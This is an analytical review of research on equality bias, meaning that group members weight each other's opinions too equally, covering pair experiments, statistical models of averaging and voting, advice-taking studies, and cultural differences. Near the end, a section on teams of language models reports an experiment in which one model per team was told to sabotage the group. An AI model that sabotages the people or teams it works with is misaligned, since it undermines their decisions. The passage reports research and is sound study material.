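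Most students knew which member of their pair was better. At the end, they rated their own and their partner's accuracy from 1 to 100, and only 10 of the 58 who completed the ratings put the wrong person ahead. Eight of those 10 were novices. The students had seen their partner's estimates and knew their partner's subject, but they had no running score. They rated the gap as small, though, with novices rating themselves slightly worse than their partners and experts rating themselves only slightly better.

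Sella and colleagues compared the ratio of the two ratings with the ratio of the two people's errors and found that novices overrated themselves and experts underrated themselves by similar amounts. The size of this effect is hard to interpret, because someone who misses by half as much need not rate themselves twice as high on a scale from 1 to 100. People who avoid extreme ratings would produce the same pattern. Most participants still rated the more accurate person higher, and that result does not depend on how they used the scale.

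This study replicates the basic finding, in that pairs of strangers again gave the better judge too little weight, this time on a different type of task and with free discussion. It does not reproduce the original measurement, because it has no equivalent of γ and did not use payment or a score to test whether people would drop the habit. Bahrami and Bang co-wrote it, so it isn't independent of the group that first reported the bias.

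### Hormones and adolescents

Two drug studies used the same task as Mahmoodi and colleagues, or a similar one, to test whether hormones change how members of a pair treat each other. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both the better and the worse members rely more on their own judgement. This corrected the equality bias in the better members but increased it in the worse ones, and the pairs gained less from cooperating overall.

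Under equality bias, the better judge listens to their partner too much and the worse judge listens too little, so no general increase or decrease in self-trust can correct both. Each person has to know whether they are the better or the worse judge and adjust accordingly.

In the oxytocin study, the researchers expected the opposite effect to testosterone, with both members giving way more, but they again expected the pair to lose accuracy. The main analysis found no such loss. An exploratory analysis of changes over time then found that, between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose, the better members became less likely to follow the worse ones and the worse members more likely to follow the better ones. Both changes would help correct equality bias. The researchers had some reason to choose this window, because they expected the drug's activity to peak at around 50 minutes. But they ran the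 analysis after their original prediction had failed, so the result justifies little more than another experiment.

*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* looks at first like evidence against the bias. It tested 18 younger and 16 older pairs of adolescents. On average, the pairs were more sensitive (better at telling right from wrong options) than their better member, by 13 per cent in the younger group and 25 per cent in the older. The adolescents chose their own answer over their partner's 49 per cent of the time in the younger group and 47 per cent in the older.

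Neither figure is much evidence for or against equality bias. The 49 and 47 per cent are averages over the better and worse members. The average would be 50 if every better member had kept their own answer 70 per cent of the time and every worse member 30 per cent, which would be close to ideal, or if everyone had kept their own answer half the time, which would be equality bias. The gain in accuracy is also compatible with equal weighting, because the weaker member of a pair was on average 70 to 76 per cent as sensitive as the stronger, and pairs whose members are fairly close in skill can do well even with equal weights.

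### Beyond pairs

All of these experiments used groups of two. Bang and Frith describe equality bias as a tendency of small groups such as panels and committees, which may well be true but is an extrapolation. A member of a pair has only one other track record to follow, whereas a member of a committee of ten has nine, and far fewer chances to compare any two people. Sella and colleagues note that people often judge expertise by how confident someone is and how much they talk, which are poor guides in some fields. These cues could lead a committee to weight its members unequally but wrongly, giving the most weight to those who talk most. That would be a different problem from equality bias, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

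Large groups also often adopt rules that weight everyone's opinion equally. In a vote, everyone counts the same even if all the voters know who is best informed. The fact that a committee votes therefore doesn't show whether its members have an equality bias.

Pareschi, Vellucci and Zanella, in *Kinetic models of collective decision-making in the presence of equality bias*, model the bias mathematically in large populations. In their models, which are of a type that physicists first developed for colliding gas particles, simulated agents change their opinions by compromising with each other and by thinking for themselves. The agents differ in competence but tend to behave as if they were as good or as bad as whomever they meet. The models can be used to work out what would happen to a population if everybody had the bias, but they can't show that people in large groups do have it, because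 Pareschi and colleagues build the bias into the agents.

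## What does equal weighting cost, and when is it right?

Equal weighting loses almost no accuracy when judges are close in skill. When they are far apart, the better judge can do better alone than the equally weighted pair. How far apart they have to be depends on the kind of judgement, and for the two simplest kinds there is an exact threshold. To use unequal weights, a group first has to find out how good each member is, and when track records are short, it will often do worse than with equal weights.

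### Pairs looking for a faint target

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested pairs of volunteers on spotting a faint target. The task was much the same as in the later experiments on equality bias, except that partners who disagreed talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers used the answers to work out each person's sensitivity, which is how quickly accuracy improves as the target gets easier to see. Someone with twice their partner's sensitivity does as well on a faint target as the partner does on one that stands out twice as much.

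In the first experiment, the worse member of each of the 15 pairs had more than half the better one's sensitivity, and the pairs' joint answers were more sensitive than the better member's alone. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's screen, to both or to neither, at random on each trial. Pairs still beat their better member when both had the same kind of display, but not when only one had the noise. Where the worse member had less than about 40 per cent of the better one's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better member alone.

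Two further experiments tested what pairs needed to beat their better member. In one, the members of 14 pairs could see each other's choices but not talk, and a randomly picked member decided each disagreement. These pairs did only about as well as their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In the other, 11 pairs talked freely but never learned the right answers, and they still beat their better member. The gain therefore came from what the members told each other about the current trial, and they did not need a track record of who had been right.

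The result for the silent pairs fits a little awkwardly with equality bias. If two people had weighted their answers equally without knowing each other's confidence, they would have done worse than the better member alone. But with 14 pairs of fairly similar people, the test could easily have missed a modest shortfall.

### The confidence-sharing model

Bahrami and colleagues explained both the gains and the losses with a single model. Each person forms an impression of how much stronger one display looked than the other, and this impression contains random noise. According to the model, people convey the size of their impression divided by the usual size of their own noise, a ratio they experience as confidence. The pair adds the two confidences, counting one display as positive and the other as negative, and picks the display that matches the sign of the total. When the two people disagree,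 the pair therefore follows whoever is more confident.

The pair's sensitivity follows in three steps. Let d be the true difference between the displays, and let s1 and s2 be the two sensitivities, each equal to 1 divided by that person's noise. One person's confidence then averages d × s1 and the other's d × s2. Both vary around those averages with a spread of 1, because each person measures confidence in units of their own noise. The sum averages d × (s1 + s2) and has a spread of √2, if the two people's noise is independent. Dividing the one by the other, and leaving out d, gives:

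pair sensitivity = (s1 + s2) / √2

A pair could do better by multiplying each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. The total would then average d × (s1² + s2²), with a spread equal to the square root of s1² + s2², and so:

best possible sensitivity = √(s1² + s2²)

Only the first of these figures can be lower than the better member's own sensitivity. If s1 is the better member's sensitivity, sharing confidence helps only when (s1 + s2)/√2 is greater than s1, so s2 must exceed (√2 − 1) × s1, or about 41 per cent of s1.

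| Better member | Worse member | Sharing confidence | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

The differences look smaller as percentages of right answers. If the better member spots a target 80 per cent of the time, a partner with 0.8 of that sensitivity spots it 75 per cent of the time, and together they reach 86 per cent under either rule. A partner with 0.3 of that sensitivity spots it 60 per cent of the time. The pair then reaches 78 per cent by sharing confidence, which is worse than the better member alone, and only 81 per cent with ideal weighting. Most of the possible gain comes from partners of similar skill, for whom equal weighting is nearly ideal.

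Two people who report their confidence honestly can do worse together than the better one would alone. This happens because a poor judge's confidence varies as much as a good judge's, but more of the variation is noise, so a poor judge is more often very sure by accident. Listeners can allow for this only if they know how good the speaker is, and they can't learn that from the confidence itself.

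The model fitted the second experiment well. When the pair's sensitivity is plotted against the worse member's, both divided by the better member's, the model predicts a line with an intercept and slope of 0.71. The fitted line had an intercept of 0.74 and a slope of 0.60. Bahrami and colleagues call such pairs optimal, meaning optimal for people who share only their confidence. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* uses the word in the same sense. The model predicts average gains over the better member of 20 per cent for that study's younger pairs and 24 per cent for its older pairs. The actual gains were 13 and 25 per cent.

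### When the weaker partner is obvious

In the 2010 experiment, nobody could have known who had the worse display on a given trial, so the pairs could hardly be blamed for doing worse than their better member. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) added noise to the same person's display throughout, choosing whoever had done worse in a preliminary test. After every trial, both members saw who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked were still significantly less sensitive than their better member.

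Another 15 pairs did not talk but marked their confidence on a five-step scale and saw each other's marks. They did about as well as their better member. The marks probably helped the better members discount their partners, since these pairs tended to do slightly better than the confidence-sharing model predicts, though the difference could be chance.

When both people had clear displays, pairs who only talked gained the most, pairs who also used marks gained less, and pairs who only used marks gained little. The exact order is tentative because each condition had about 15 pairs, but the results suggest that free discussion works well for colleagues of similar skill and is risky when their skills differ widely.

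Following the surer person can also fail when the two are equally good. *Does interaction matter?* describes an earlier finding by Koriat that always taking the more confident answer can beat both members of a pair, even if they never meet. But on some questions, the people who feel sure tend to be wrong. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Koriat found that pairs still rely on confidence in those cases and do worse than individuals. Weighting by general competence would not fix this, because the better judge is misled as well.

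### Averaging two numbers

For numerical estimates, equal weighting usually means taking the average. Suppose two judges are unbiased and their errors are independent. The error of the average is half the sum of their errors, so its average square is a quarter of the sum of their error variances, where a judge's variance is their average squared error. The average beats the better judge when:

(better variance + worse variance) / 4 < better variance

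This simplifies to the worse judge's variance being less than three times the better judge's. The worse judge's spread (the square root of the variance) must therefore be less than about 1.73 times the better judge's.

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same threshold and the ideal weights, which are inversely proportional to the judges' variances. If one judge's variance is a third of the other's, the better judge should get three-quarters of the weight.

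| Spreads of the two judges | Better judge alone | Equal average | Ideal weights | Better judge's ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 69% |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 80% |

In the terms used for the pairs' task, the worse judge needs at least 58 per cent of the better one's precision for averaging to help, compared with 41 per cent for sharing confidence. Sharing confidence tolerates a wider gap because people who divide their impression by their own noise have already partly corrected for their imprecision, whereas a bare number includes no such correction.

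Correlated errors make the threshold stricter. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, an even split beats the better judge alone only when the worse one's spread is less than 1.38 times the better one's. The pairs in the number-line experiment by Sella and colleagues were close to their own limit. Given how far its experts and novices typically missed, an even split would have missed by about 45 units, no better than the expert alone, and the ideal weighting by about 42. Equality bias would have lost those pairs nearly all the benefit of working together, but that benefit was only about 3 units.

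### How well does a group need to know its members?

A group never knows its members' true variances, so it has to estimate them from past results or impressions. The resulting weights are partly wrong, and whether they beat equal weights depends on how wrong they are.

The squared error of the weighted average is a parabola in the better judge's share of the weight, with its lowest point at the ideal share. A weight therefore beats an even split if it is closer to the ideal than 50 per cent is. With spreads of 10 and 15, the ideal share is 69 per cent and any share between 50 and 88 per cent is an improvement, so even a rough idea of who is better will help. With spreads of 10 and 11, the ideal is 55 per cent and the useful range stops just short of 60, so a group that overrates the difference only slightly would do better to weight the judges equally.

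This also gives a rough idea of how long a track record has to be. Suppose two judges' errors are unbiased and independent and follow a bell curve, and the group estimates each variance from the same number of past judgements. With spreads of 10 and 11, weights based on the record beat equal weights, on average, only after about 110 scored judgements per person. With spreads of 10 and 12 it takes about 30, and with 10 and 15 fewer than ten. Few committees have 110 scored judgements from anybody, but a group can detect a gap wide enough to matter quite quickly.

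Bednarik and Schultze reach a similar conclusion with a model in which one person misjudges the ratio of the two variances by some factor. Weighting by perceived skill beats averaging when the real difference is at least moderate and the person has a rough sense of it. Averaging is better when the difference is small or hard to see. Mistakes about skill also do less harm than one might expect. If two equally good judges with a spread of 10 simply average, their joint estimate has a spread of 7.1. If one of them wrongly thinks their own variance is a third of the other's, and weights the estimates accordingly, the spread is 7.9, which is still much better than the 10 of either judge alone.

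To weight a whole panel unequally, the group must estimate a weight for every member, and each estimate adds error. Bednarik and Schultze cite several studies in which simple averages usually did better than unequal weights, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, also cite a mathematical result that equal weights have less variance than weights fitted to past data by least squares, the standard statistical method. Fitted weights vary because they depend on which forecasters happened to have a few lucky years, while equal weights are slightly wrong in the same way every time.

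The problem is worse when forecasters' errors are strongly correlated, as economists' seem to be. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and both have a spread of 10, each should get half the weight. If the second one's spread is 11, the first should get 73 per cent of the weight, and if it is 12.5, the first should get all of it. A few unlucky forecasts are enough to make someone's measured spread 12.5 when it is really 10. Simple averages therefore do well in economic forecasting partly because the forecasters are hard to tell apart. The same reasoning doesn't support giving a trainee and a specialist equal weight.

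### Averaging or choosing

Many people given two opinions pick the one they trust more instead of combining them. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared this with averaging in a 2009 paper that Bednarik and Schultze summarise. In Soll and Larrick's model, the better strategy depends on how much the judges differ in ability, how likely the person choosing is to identify the better judge, and how much the information behind the two estimates overlaps. For unbiased and independent judges, the effects of the first two factors can be worked out in a few lines.

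When two judges' errors have spreads of 10 and 15, averaging their estimates gives a mean squared error of 81, and the better judge alone gives 100. Averaging is therefore more accurate even if the chooser always picks the better judge. With spreads of 10 and 20, averaging gives 125, while choosing gives 100 if the chooser picks the better judge and 400 if not. Choosing is then more accurate only if the chooser is right more than about 92 per cent of the time. With spreads of 10 and 30, that threshold is still about 81 per cent.

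Choosing one judge's estimate over the average looks better when both judges share a bias. Their estimates then fall on opposite sides of the truth less often, so averaging cancels less error and finding the better judge matters more. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, use the term bracketing for estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth.

In Soll and Larrick's four experiments, people chose one of the two estimates in nearly half of cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and settled somewhere in between in the remaining three in ten or so. Those who averaged often were usually more accurate than those who chose often. Bednarik and Schultze argue that settling in between deserves more credit. They compared weighting judges by perceived skill with averaging the estimates unless one judge seems to have at least three times the other's variance, in which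 case only the lower-variance judge's estimate is used. Weighting did better in most situations because choosing the wrong judge greatly increases error, whereas misjudged weights still give the better judge some influence.

### Votes

If the voters in a yes-or-no decision are independent and the group knows how often each is right, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right (Manfredi, 2026, *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*). A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. The logarithms are 2.20 and 0.41, so the first voter should outweigh five voters like the second.

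In a committee with one member who is right 90 per cent of the time and four who are right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority is right 79 per cent of the time. With ideal weights, the other four can never outvote the expert, so the committee is right 90 per cent of the time, 11 points more than with equal votes. If the best member is right only 70 per cent of the time, a simple majority is right 71.7 per cent of the time and ideal weights raise that to 72.1 per cent, a gain of only 0.4 points.

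Manfredi notes that groups usually cannot observe how reliable their voters are, and proposes estimating it with a short test. Participants write multiple-choice questions on the issue, review one another's questions, and then answer some that they neither wrote nor reviewed. Their scores set the weights of their votes, within limits so that nobody dominates. Manfredi proves that weights which rise with competence improve the average quality of the combined signal whenever voters differ. Decisions are also more accurate in the numerical examples, but these cover only particular weights and mixes of voters. The proof assumes that competence is known. The analysis also leaves out cheating, which is a large omission because participants would write the test that decides their own influence.

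### Small select crowds

A large group can compromise between equal and fitted weights by ranking people on past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the best few equally. Albert Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in 2014 with simulations and 90 existing datasets, and found that the average of about five top-ranked judges was accurate across a wide range of conditions. Soll says in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, where he and Larrick work, that the method is meant for cases with perhaps 30, 40 or 100 people to choose from.

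Averaging only the best judges works mainly because judges' errors are correlated. In a crowd of twenty judges, five might have a typical error of 10 and the other fifteen a typical error of 20. If all their errors are independent, the average of all twenty has a typical error of 4.0 and the average of the best five has 4.5, so leaving out the weaker judges makes the estimate worse. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.4, the typical error is 11.5 for all twenty and 7.2 for the best five. Including the weaker fifteen then cancels very little independent error and increases the shared error.

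One good judge alone, with a typical error of 10, would also beat that whole crowd. But a group that relied on one person would have to pick one of the five good judges about nine times in ten to do better than the crowd. Averaging five people allows more mistakes in choosing them. If one of the five is a weaker judge, the typical error rises to 8.8, and with two it is 10.2, which is still lower than the whole crowd's. Averaging also requires only a rough ranking of people, which is easier than estimating a precise weight for each.

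*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports a similar result from fantasy football, where millions of people pick English Premier League players and score points for how those players do in real matches. Smaller crowds chosen in advance for their past performance beat the larger crowd. Many participants would have done better by copying one person who had done well before. Fantasy football is unusually well suited to selecting people on past performance, because everyone makes the same kind of prediction many times and gets a score for each.

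When Pareschi and colleagues simulated populations in which everyone has equality bias, the agents made worse decisions than they could have, as one would expect from the crowd of twenty above. The same bias should do much less harm when the gap in competence is narrower.

### Teams of language models

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports something like equality bias in groups of AI models. Teams of four language models discussed a problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In two of the tasks, they ranked fifteen items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht, and in a third they ranked candidates for student president. One model in each team had all the relevant expert information.

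When the teams knew which model was the expert, their errors were still 82 per cent larger than the expert's own on the moon task, 59 per cent larger on the yacht task and 74 per cent larger on the election task. When they did not know, the figures were 79, 56 and 99 per cent, so naming the expert helped only on the election task. Compromise may explain why teams did worse than the expert even when they knew who it was. In the transcripts of the moon and election tasks, teams fell further short of the expert when the other models proposed a middle position (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and came closer when those models deferred to the expert. The shortfall also grew as teams went from two members to eight.

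In Pappu and colleagues' tests on five standard AI benchmarks, teams that knew the expert beat their best single model on four, scoring 36 per cent against 29 on the hardest. They also write that such teams did up to 41.1 per cent worse, but that figure is for teams that did not know the expert, and it compares them with a hypothetical team that gets a question right whenever any member does. The evidence that teams keep averaging even when they know the expert therefore comes mostly from the three ranking tasks. Those tasks used two small models from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

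In another experiment, one member of each team had the worst possible ranking and was told to sabotage the group, but the teams' results barely suffered. If nobody has much more influence than anyone else, a hostile or badly mistaken member, even an expert, can do only limited damage. A group that can't check its experts may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for that protection.

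## Why do people not simply follow the better judge?

Research on advice seems to contradict equality bias. In the pair experiments, people gave a partner's opinion nearly as much weight as their own. In advice studies, which are far more numerous, people give their own estimate more weight than an equally good one from someone else, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Any explanation of equality bias has to fit both findings.

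### How far people move towards advice

Researchers usually study advice with the judge-advisor task. One person, the judge, estimates a number such as the distance between two cities, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

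A judge who first says 600 km, sees advice of 800 km and settles on 680 km has moved 80 km of the 200 km towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, adopting it gives 1, and splitting the difference gives 0.5, which is ideal when the two people are equally good judges.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39, meaning that on average people moved 39 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the advice. The true figure may be lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and because researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

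The average also hides large differences between tasks and conditions. Sampling error accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the results. When judges knew nothing in particular about the advisor, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 per cent on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, found the reverse when 177 people judged photographs of faces, giving advice a weight of 0.54 on a face's age and 0.39 on how trustworthy it looked. The advice on age was the average of 154 earlier participants' estimates, so it should have received much more than half the weight, but the researchers did not tell the judges where it came from.

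### A weak response to competence

Of the factors that Bailey and colleagues tested together, only the advisor's apparent quality independently predicted how far people moved towards the advice. People moved 32 per cent of the way when the advisor seemed poor, 37 per cent when the advisor seemed neutral and 48 per cent when the advisor seemed good. If errors are unbiased and independent, the formula for ideal weights can be used to work out how accurate an advisor would have to be, relative to the person advised, for each figure to be right.

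| How the advisor seemed | Weight people gave | Advisor's typical error, relative to the judge's, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 32% | 1.46 times |
| Neutral | 37% | 1.30 times |
| Good | 48% | 1.04 times |

People therefore treated good advisors as if they were very slightly worse than themselves. The ideal weights can't be known exactly, because the studies described advisors in different ways, from "expert" to the average of many earlier answers. But an advisor who makes half the judge's typical error deserves 80 per cent of the weight. When Bailey and colleagues adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the three weights fell to 29, 36 and 41 per cent, making the estimated response to quality even smaller.

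People hardly distinguished poor advisors from neutral ones. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people treated the two the same, although the difference was just statistically significant in their main model. They suggest that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice from a stranger than to the chance of good advice, and so treat a stranger much like someone with a poor record.

The results on pairs are similar. Arbitrators followed better partners only about 10 percentage points more often than worse ones, although the better partners were right about 40 points more often. In both kinds of study, people respond to competence, but far too little, which is mainly what equality bias refers to. They also somewhat favour their own opinion, which is called egocentric discounting.

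People may lean toward their own estimate more in advice studies than in pair experiments because judges know the reasons for their own estimate but see only a number from the advisor. In 111 of the 129 datasets, judge and advisor communicated only through a computer. Partners in the pair experiments saw the same displays and told each other how confident they were, so they knew more about why the other person might be right.

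Leaning towards one's own opinion adds little error by itself. If two equally good judges each have a typical error of 10, giving the advice 39 per cent of the weight produces an error of 7.2, against 7.1 for an even split. Responding too weakly to a difference in skill can add much more. A judge with a typical error of 20 who gives 48 per cent of the weight to an advisor with a typical error of 10 has an error of 11.5. Copying the advisor would give an error of 10, and the ideal weights would give 8.9.

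Even between equals, though, an average weight of 39 per cent is harmless only if people give the advice about that weight each time. Someone who copies the advisor 39 per cent of the time and otherwise ignores the advice has the same average weight but gains nothing, because each final answer is just one person's estimate. Soll and Larrick found that people often do pick one of the two estimates, so they probably lose part of the benefit of averaging.

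### Not knowing who is better

Equality bias persisted when both partners could see their running scores, so people's weak response to competence is not simply due to ignorance of who is better. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* proposes that people judge advisors by how often the advisors agree with them, and give agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. Participants in the study learned how accurate simulated advisors were whether or not they were told the right answers, provided that the advisors' judgements were independent of their own.

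Trust became distorted when people's errors were correlated with their advisors' errors. Suppose someone is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. An independent advisor who is right on 90 per cent will agree with them 74 per cent of the time. An advisor who is right on only 80 per cent, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with theirs, will agree 84 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the second advisor seems better, although the first is more accurate and makes different mistakes. People who judge advisors by agreement will therefore tend to trust those whose opinions add least to their own.

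Shared errors can't explain the result with visible scores, and pairs do seem to notice who is worth believing. In two experiments in *On confidence in individual and group decision-making*, Bang measured how well each person's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. When partners disagreed, they sided more often with the one whose confidence better indicated accuracy. Pairs whose skills differed also did better than they would have by always taking the more confident answer. But Bang found no change in performance between the first 128 trials and the last 128, so more experience together did not seem to help. The pairs apparently did not act strongly enough on their sense of whom to believe.

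### Matching each other's confidence

People can also hide their competence by adjusting how confident they sound. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises the experiments that first demonstrated this confidence matching. Partners answered separately, then saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and a computer adopted the more confident answer for the pair. Over many trials, the partners' ratings became more alike than when they worked alone, especially if they were told the right answers.

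If a pair always goes with the more confident person's answer, someone who usually rates their confidence as 2 out of 6 will almost never prevail over someone who usually says 5. If both move their ratings towards the middle, each wins some of the disagreements. This is useful when the two are equally good judges who use the scale differently, but not when one is better.

Bang tested an extreme version by converting both partners' confidence ratings to a common scale and then picking the more confident answer. This improved accuracy for partners of similar skill but reduced it when the worse partner had less than about 60 per cent of the better one's sensitivity.

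The computer's rule rewarded matching, so people might not match without it. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* tested this with 105 pairs answering general-knowledge questions. The gap between partners' confidence narrowed by 5.8 points after they talked, by 6.8 points when they only saw each other's answers and ratings, and by 0.3 points when they worked alone. This is weaker evidence of a lasting habit than the earlier experiments, because the convergence was on a single question, and sensible people would also converge if they had learned something from each other. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* again found lasting convergence, in a task where people judged the direction of moving dots.

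Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, asked whether people feel more or less sure after matching a partner's confidence, or only report their confidence differently. Their two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, used simulated partners who were right 80 per cent of the time but sounded either underconfident or overconfident. On a third of trials, participants could look at an easier version of the display before giving a final answer. People tend to look again when they feel unsure, so participants' choices gave a rough measure of their private confidence.

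In an experiment by Friedemann and colleagues, participants matched their partner's confidence both with and without feedback. Without feedback, they also changed their requests for a second look, which suggests that the partner had altered how sure they felt. When they received feedback on every trial and the more confident answer counted for the pair, they changed their ratings but not their requests. They seem to have kept an accurate private sense of their confidence and adjusted what they reported so that neither partner dominated. The researchers had told participants that their partners were about as good as they were, so evening out influence was reasonable.

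Matching can't fully explain equality bias, because the ideal weights in the original experiments already allowed for matching, and arbitrators still gave the better partner too little weight. Matching causes an additional loss by lowering the best result the pair could achieve.

### Returning influence

People may also listen to those who listen to them. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, tested this with students in Freiburg. On each trial, 91 small blobs flashed up in quick succession, and the participant marked where the first one had appeared. The participant then saw a partner's estimate, and one of the two revised their answer. Participants thought their partners were people in other rooms, but a computer generated the partners' answers.

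In the first experiment, 20 participants worked with three partners whose first estimates were equally accurate. On average, one partner moved 55 per cent of the way towards the participant's estimate and another moved 30 per cent. The third never revised an estimate, so participants could not tell how open to influence that partner was. Three participants were excluded from the main analysis, but the findings were still significant when their data were included.

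Participants moved 36 per cent of the way towards their partners on average, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. They moved further towards the responsive partner than towards the other two, although they rated all three as about equally accurate. They also liked the responsive partner more than the stubborn one (7.6 against 5.9 out of 10). They seem to have rewarded the responsive partner for listening to them. Mahmoodi and colleagues suggest that people punish partners who ignore them, but this experiment gives little support for that, because participants treated the stubborn partner and the one who never revised about the same.

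In the second experiment, 30 new participants had a single partner who moved about 50 per cent of the way towards their estimates in one half of the session and 7 per cent in the other. Participants gave this partner's estimates about 6 percentage points more weight in the responsive half. Another 30 people did the same task but believed their partner was a computer. They gave it no more weight in the responsive half, but their average weight over the whole session was higher, at 42 per cent against 34 for the first group. The advice was equally accurate in both groups, and the ideal weight was near 50 per cent, so believing that the partner was human moved people further from the ideal.

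Reciprocity could push a pair towards equal influence. A better judge who usually overrules a partner, even rightly, may find that the partner stops listening, and can prevent this by sometimes giving way. But the effect looks too small to produce equality bias alone. The partner's openness changed by 43 points and the participants' by only 6. Worse members of pairs would have had to follow their better partners at least 20 points more often to do well, though this comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Mahmoodi and colleagues also kept the partner's accuracy constant, so it is unclear whether people keep returning influence to someone who is plainly worse.

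### Sharing blame and being left out

Bang and Frith suggest that equal weighting helps people avoid conflict or share responsibility. If two people decide together, neither has to take all the blame for a mistake. This could explain why a better judge gives way too often. It is less convincing for the worse judge, who could escape most of the blame by deferring to the better one. None of the experiments here varied who would be held responsible, and little was at stake in spotting a slightly darker circle. The motive may matter more on a medical panel or a hiring committee, where mistakes have consequences and colleagues remember them.

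Fear of exclusion better fits the behaviour of both worse and better judges. Worse judges may hold on to their own answers because deferring every time would leave them with no part in the task, and better judges may give way because constantly overruling someone is unpleasant. Mahmoodi and colleagues cite earlier findings that being ignored, even in a virtual game, can damage a person's self-image. Friedemann and colleagues cite research in which people sought balanced influence to keep a group together, and even young children preferred groups with equal influence. Any such motive must also have outweighed the payment for correct decisions in one version of the pair experiments.

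In Mahmoodi and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated their own performance lower when the partner ignored them, although their ratings of the partner did not change. Hurt pride may not be the reason, because people who thought they were working with a computer lowered their self-ratings by about as much. Participants may simply have taken the partner's final answer as a clue to where the blob had been, and concluded that they had done badly when it was far from their own. The drop in self-ratings can't explain reciprocity, which appeared only with supposedly human partners.

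A clearer test would be to repeat the original pair task and tell some participants that their partner was a computer with the same track record. If politeness and fear of exclusion cause equality bias, those participants should follow the better judge much more consistently.

### Hormone studies

The testosterone and oxytocin trials were both small. In *Testosterone disrupts human collaboration by increasing egocentric choices*, Wright, Bahrami and colleagues (2012) tested 17 pairs of women on two days, once after testosterone and once after a placebo. Both members of a pair took the same treatment, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which it was. Testosterone did not change how well each woman spotted the target on her own. When the two disagreed, the woman who announced the joint decision sided with herself roughly 62% of the time after testosterone and 56% after the placebo (average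 ratios of siding with herself to siding with her partner of 1.61 and 1.26).

The better and worse members did not differ significantly in how often they sided with themselves, with or without the hormone. In a pair that weighted opinions well, the better member would have done so much more often than the worse one. On the placebo day, members therefore showed the same pattern as in the later experiments on equality bias, along with a slight lean towards their own answers.

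Testosterone made the women favour their own judgement more, without making them more responsive to competence. Wright and colleagues think it may increase the desire for status, but greater confidence would produce the same choices, and they did not measure it. The sample was small and entirely female. The size of the effect was also unrelated to the women's blood testosterone levels, which makes a direct effect of the hormone harder to establish.

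*Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* reports a trial in which 22 pairs of men took oxytocin and 21 pairs took a placebo. The trial found no overall difference between the groups in how often the men sided with themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that the men were less prone to equality bias late in the session, but it rests on only about 14 joint decisions per man. The change in the better members was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the change in the worse members was not significant (p = 0.1).

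The researchers offer two explanations for the late effect. The drug may have reached its peak at that point, or it may have helped the men gradually learn which of them was better. To tell these apart, they propose waiting 50 minutes after the dose and then running a short session, which would give the men little time to learn about each other. If the effect is real and comes from learning, it should shrink or disappear in that session.

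## Does the pattern hold across cultures?

The social explanations for equality bias, such as fear of exclusion and returning influence, depend on manners, so the bias might be stronger in some societies than in others. So far, researchers have found it in each of the few countries where they have looked. They have compared more countries on two related behaviours. Differences between countries seem small in how far people move towards advice, and larger in how readily they go along with a majority.

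### Responding to competence is not the same as listening more

Cultures could differ in how strongly people respond to competence, how much weight they give other opinions overall, and how readily they yield to a majority they can see. The first two are easy to confuse, but they affect accuracy differently. Suppose two people estimate many quantities without bias and with independent errors. The better judge typically misses by 10 and the worse one by 20. Each then hears the other's estimate and moves part of the way towards it.

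| Habit | Weight given to a worse partner | Weight given to a better partner | Better judge's error afterwards | Worse judge's error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens little, weak response to competence | 30% | 40% | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| Listens a lot, weak response to competence | 50% | 60% | 11.2 | 10.0 |
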